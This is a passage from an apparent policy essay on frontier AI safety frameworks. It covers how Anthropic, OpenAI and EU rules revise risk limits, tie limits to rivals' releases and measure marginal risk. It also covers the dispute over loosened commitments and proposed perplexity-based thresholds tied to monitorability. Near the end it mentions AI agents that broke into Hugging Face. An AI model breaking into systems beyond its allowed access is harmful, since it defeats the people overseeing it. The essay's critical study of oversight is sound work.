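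The last step applies only to loosening a limit. A developer that discovers during a release that its limit is too lax should tighten it immediately, as OpenAI did in August. If a looser limit can't wait, the model under review can stay subject to the old one.

The law covers parts of this procedure. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires the developer to score its models again. Anthropic's 2025 policy went a little further by requiring the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also had to publish the changes with a changelog before they took effect. But Zhu compared versions of the policy and found changes that Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had left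 out, so the full texts matter more than a company's summary of them.

Anthropic keeps a better record of changes to its Roadmap than of changes to its capability thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. For the goal of outdoing the bug bounty programme with automated red-teaming, it gives the February 2026 text, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October. Readers can check that Anthropic didn't lower the goal before declaring success. The company could keep the same kind of record for its thresholds.

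OpenAI has lost some of its structure for independent approval. In late July 2026 it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work among other teams. The Russian technology site iXBT reported this, citing the Financial Times, in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group still exists, so the change doesn't prove that review has weakened. But no single team is now responsible for defending the old limits while the company writes new ones.

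### Limits that depend on rivals

Some limits move without any revision, because the developer has tied them to what other companies do. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
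- assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Anthropic's marginal risk analysis has a similar effect, subject to approval by the board and the Trust. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Risk Reports must assess the overall risk as well as the marginal risk. This is more honest than reporting only Anthropic's own share, but Anthropic can still declare the industry's total risk unacceptably high and go ahead with its own model.

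The EU Code also has a rule that depends on rivals' models. Signatories have to protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model, and nobody can recall the downloadable one, so the comparison won't suddenly fail. But "inferior" can be hard to apply. A small model trained on biology data might be worse than a downloadable one at almost everything and better at the one thing a terrorist wants, so the developer needs to compare dangerous abilities as well as general ones.

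Small additions can still produce a large total. Suppose that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year, and that four developers each release two models, every one of which adds 0.3 points. The total becomes

1.0 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4%

If each release may add up to 0.5 percentage points of risk, all eight pass. A limit of 2% on the total would have stopped the fourth. Marginal comparisons also make later releases look safer as the total risk grows, because the first release adds 30% to the existing risk and the eighth adds only about 10%.

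A fixed baseline prevents some of this drift. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI compares how much a model helps novices make biological weapons with how much the tools available in 2021 did. A new model therefore can't pass just because last year's models were nearly as helpful.

Safeguards can also weaken over time. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models. Three block 95% of attacks and the fourth blocks 60%. Attackers will use the fourth, where 40% of attempts succeed. If the other three now loosen their safeguards to block 65%, they add almost no risk, because attackers still do better with the fourth. But if the fourth then improves its safeguards to block 95%, attackers will move to the other three, where 35% of attempts will succeed. Only 5% would succeed if those three had kept their old safeguards.

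Each adjustment was harmless when the company made it, but together they cancelled the benefit of the rival's improvement. None of OpenAI's four conditions requires the company to restore its safeguards once the rival has fixed the problem. It would help to give every such adjustment an expiry date and require a fresh comparison before any renewal. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. The company delayed Astra, the first model for which loosening the rules would have been most tempting.

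### The dispute over loosened commitments

Critics mainly charge that companies promise strict limits while their models are far from reaching them, then relax those limits as the models get close. In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. He also complained that its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

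Dario Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz praised him for doing so while disagreeing with parts of the reply. Amodei listed costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos, very aggressive filtering of biology requests and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety or security reasons. But Calvin had questioned whether anything obliges the company to do so next time, and the list doesn't fully address that. Amodei's answer was flexibility, which allows a company to be less cautious as well as more cautious.

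The defenders' case rests on more than trust in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by returning to their original goals. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that declares it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections has a strong reason to build them. Anthropic believes this worked for Level 3, where the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that Roadmap goals can apply the same pressure without impossible promises.

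The red-teaming goal is some evidence for this, since Anthropic finished it almost three months early without being bound to. But it was a research project that didn't conflict with any product launch. A goal that did would be a harder test. The old commitment had an advantage in such cases, because missing it meant not releasing the model.

Defenders also argue that a company that stops alone lets less careful developers take the lead. Calvin complained about Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place." The argument could justify almost any release if the company alone decides how close its rivals are and how careless they would be. Every company can make the same argument about the others, so Stelling and colleagues' worry about a general lowering of standards applies here too.

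The record on timing is mixed. OpenAI loosened parts of its framework in April 2025, ten months before releasing the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and became stricter once its models approached Critical. Anthropic rewrote its policy nine months after first applying Level 3, and acknowledged that it wanted to do so before reaching the higher levels. Anthropic described this as candour about promises it expected to be unable to keep, while critics said the change came when the promises would have started to matter. Both descriptions fit, but a company that foresees trouble with one requirement can revise that requirement and keep the others.

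Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that clearly required it. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its weight security and alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called this precautionary and said no incident had prompted it. Days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy on the eve of its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. A six-week delay doesn't resolve that criticism, but it weakens the claim that a company can't pause at all while its rivals continue.

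Anthropic and OpenAI both now want outside rules to solve the problem. Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. They complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

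They propose basing the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next word (or part of a word) the probabilities p₁ to p_N over a text of N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to compute, saturates more slowly than a quiz and is hard to reinterpret afterwards, so it avoids the vagueness of "significantly help". OpenAI has started to publish its own perplexity figures.

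Perplexity has weaknesses as a safety limit. Companies would have to use the same secret texts, because a model that has seen the texts in training will predict them too well, and adjust for differences in how models divide words. Much of the ability that worries regulators also comes from later training, tools and computing time, which perplexity doesn't capture well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous partly because of how OpenAI had set them up. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That would require an agreed measure of monitorability and a limit on how much of it a developer may lose, which OpenAI left unspecified when it released Astra.
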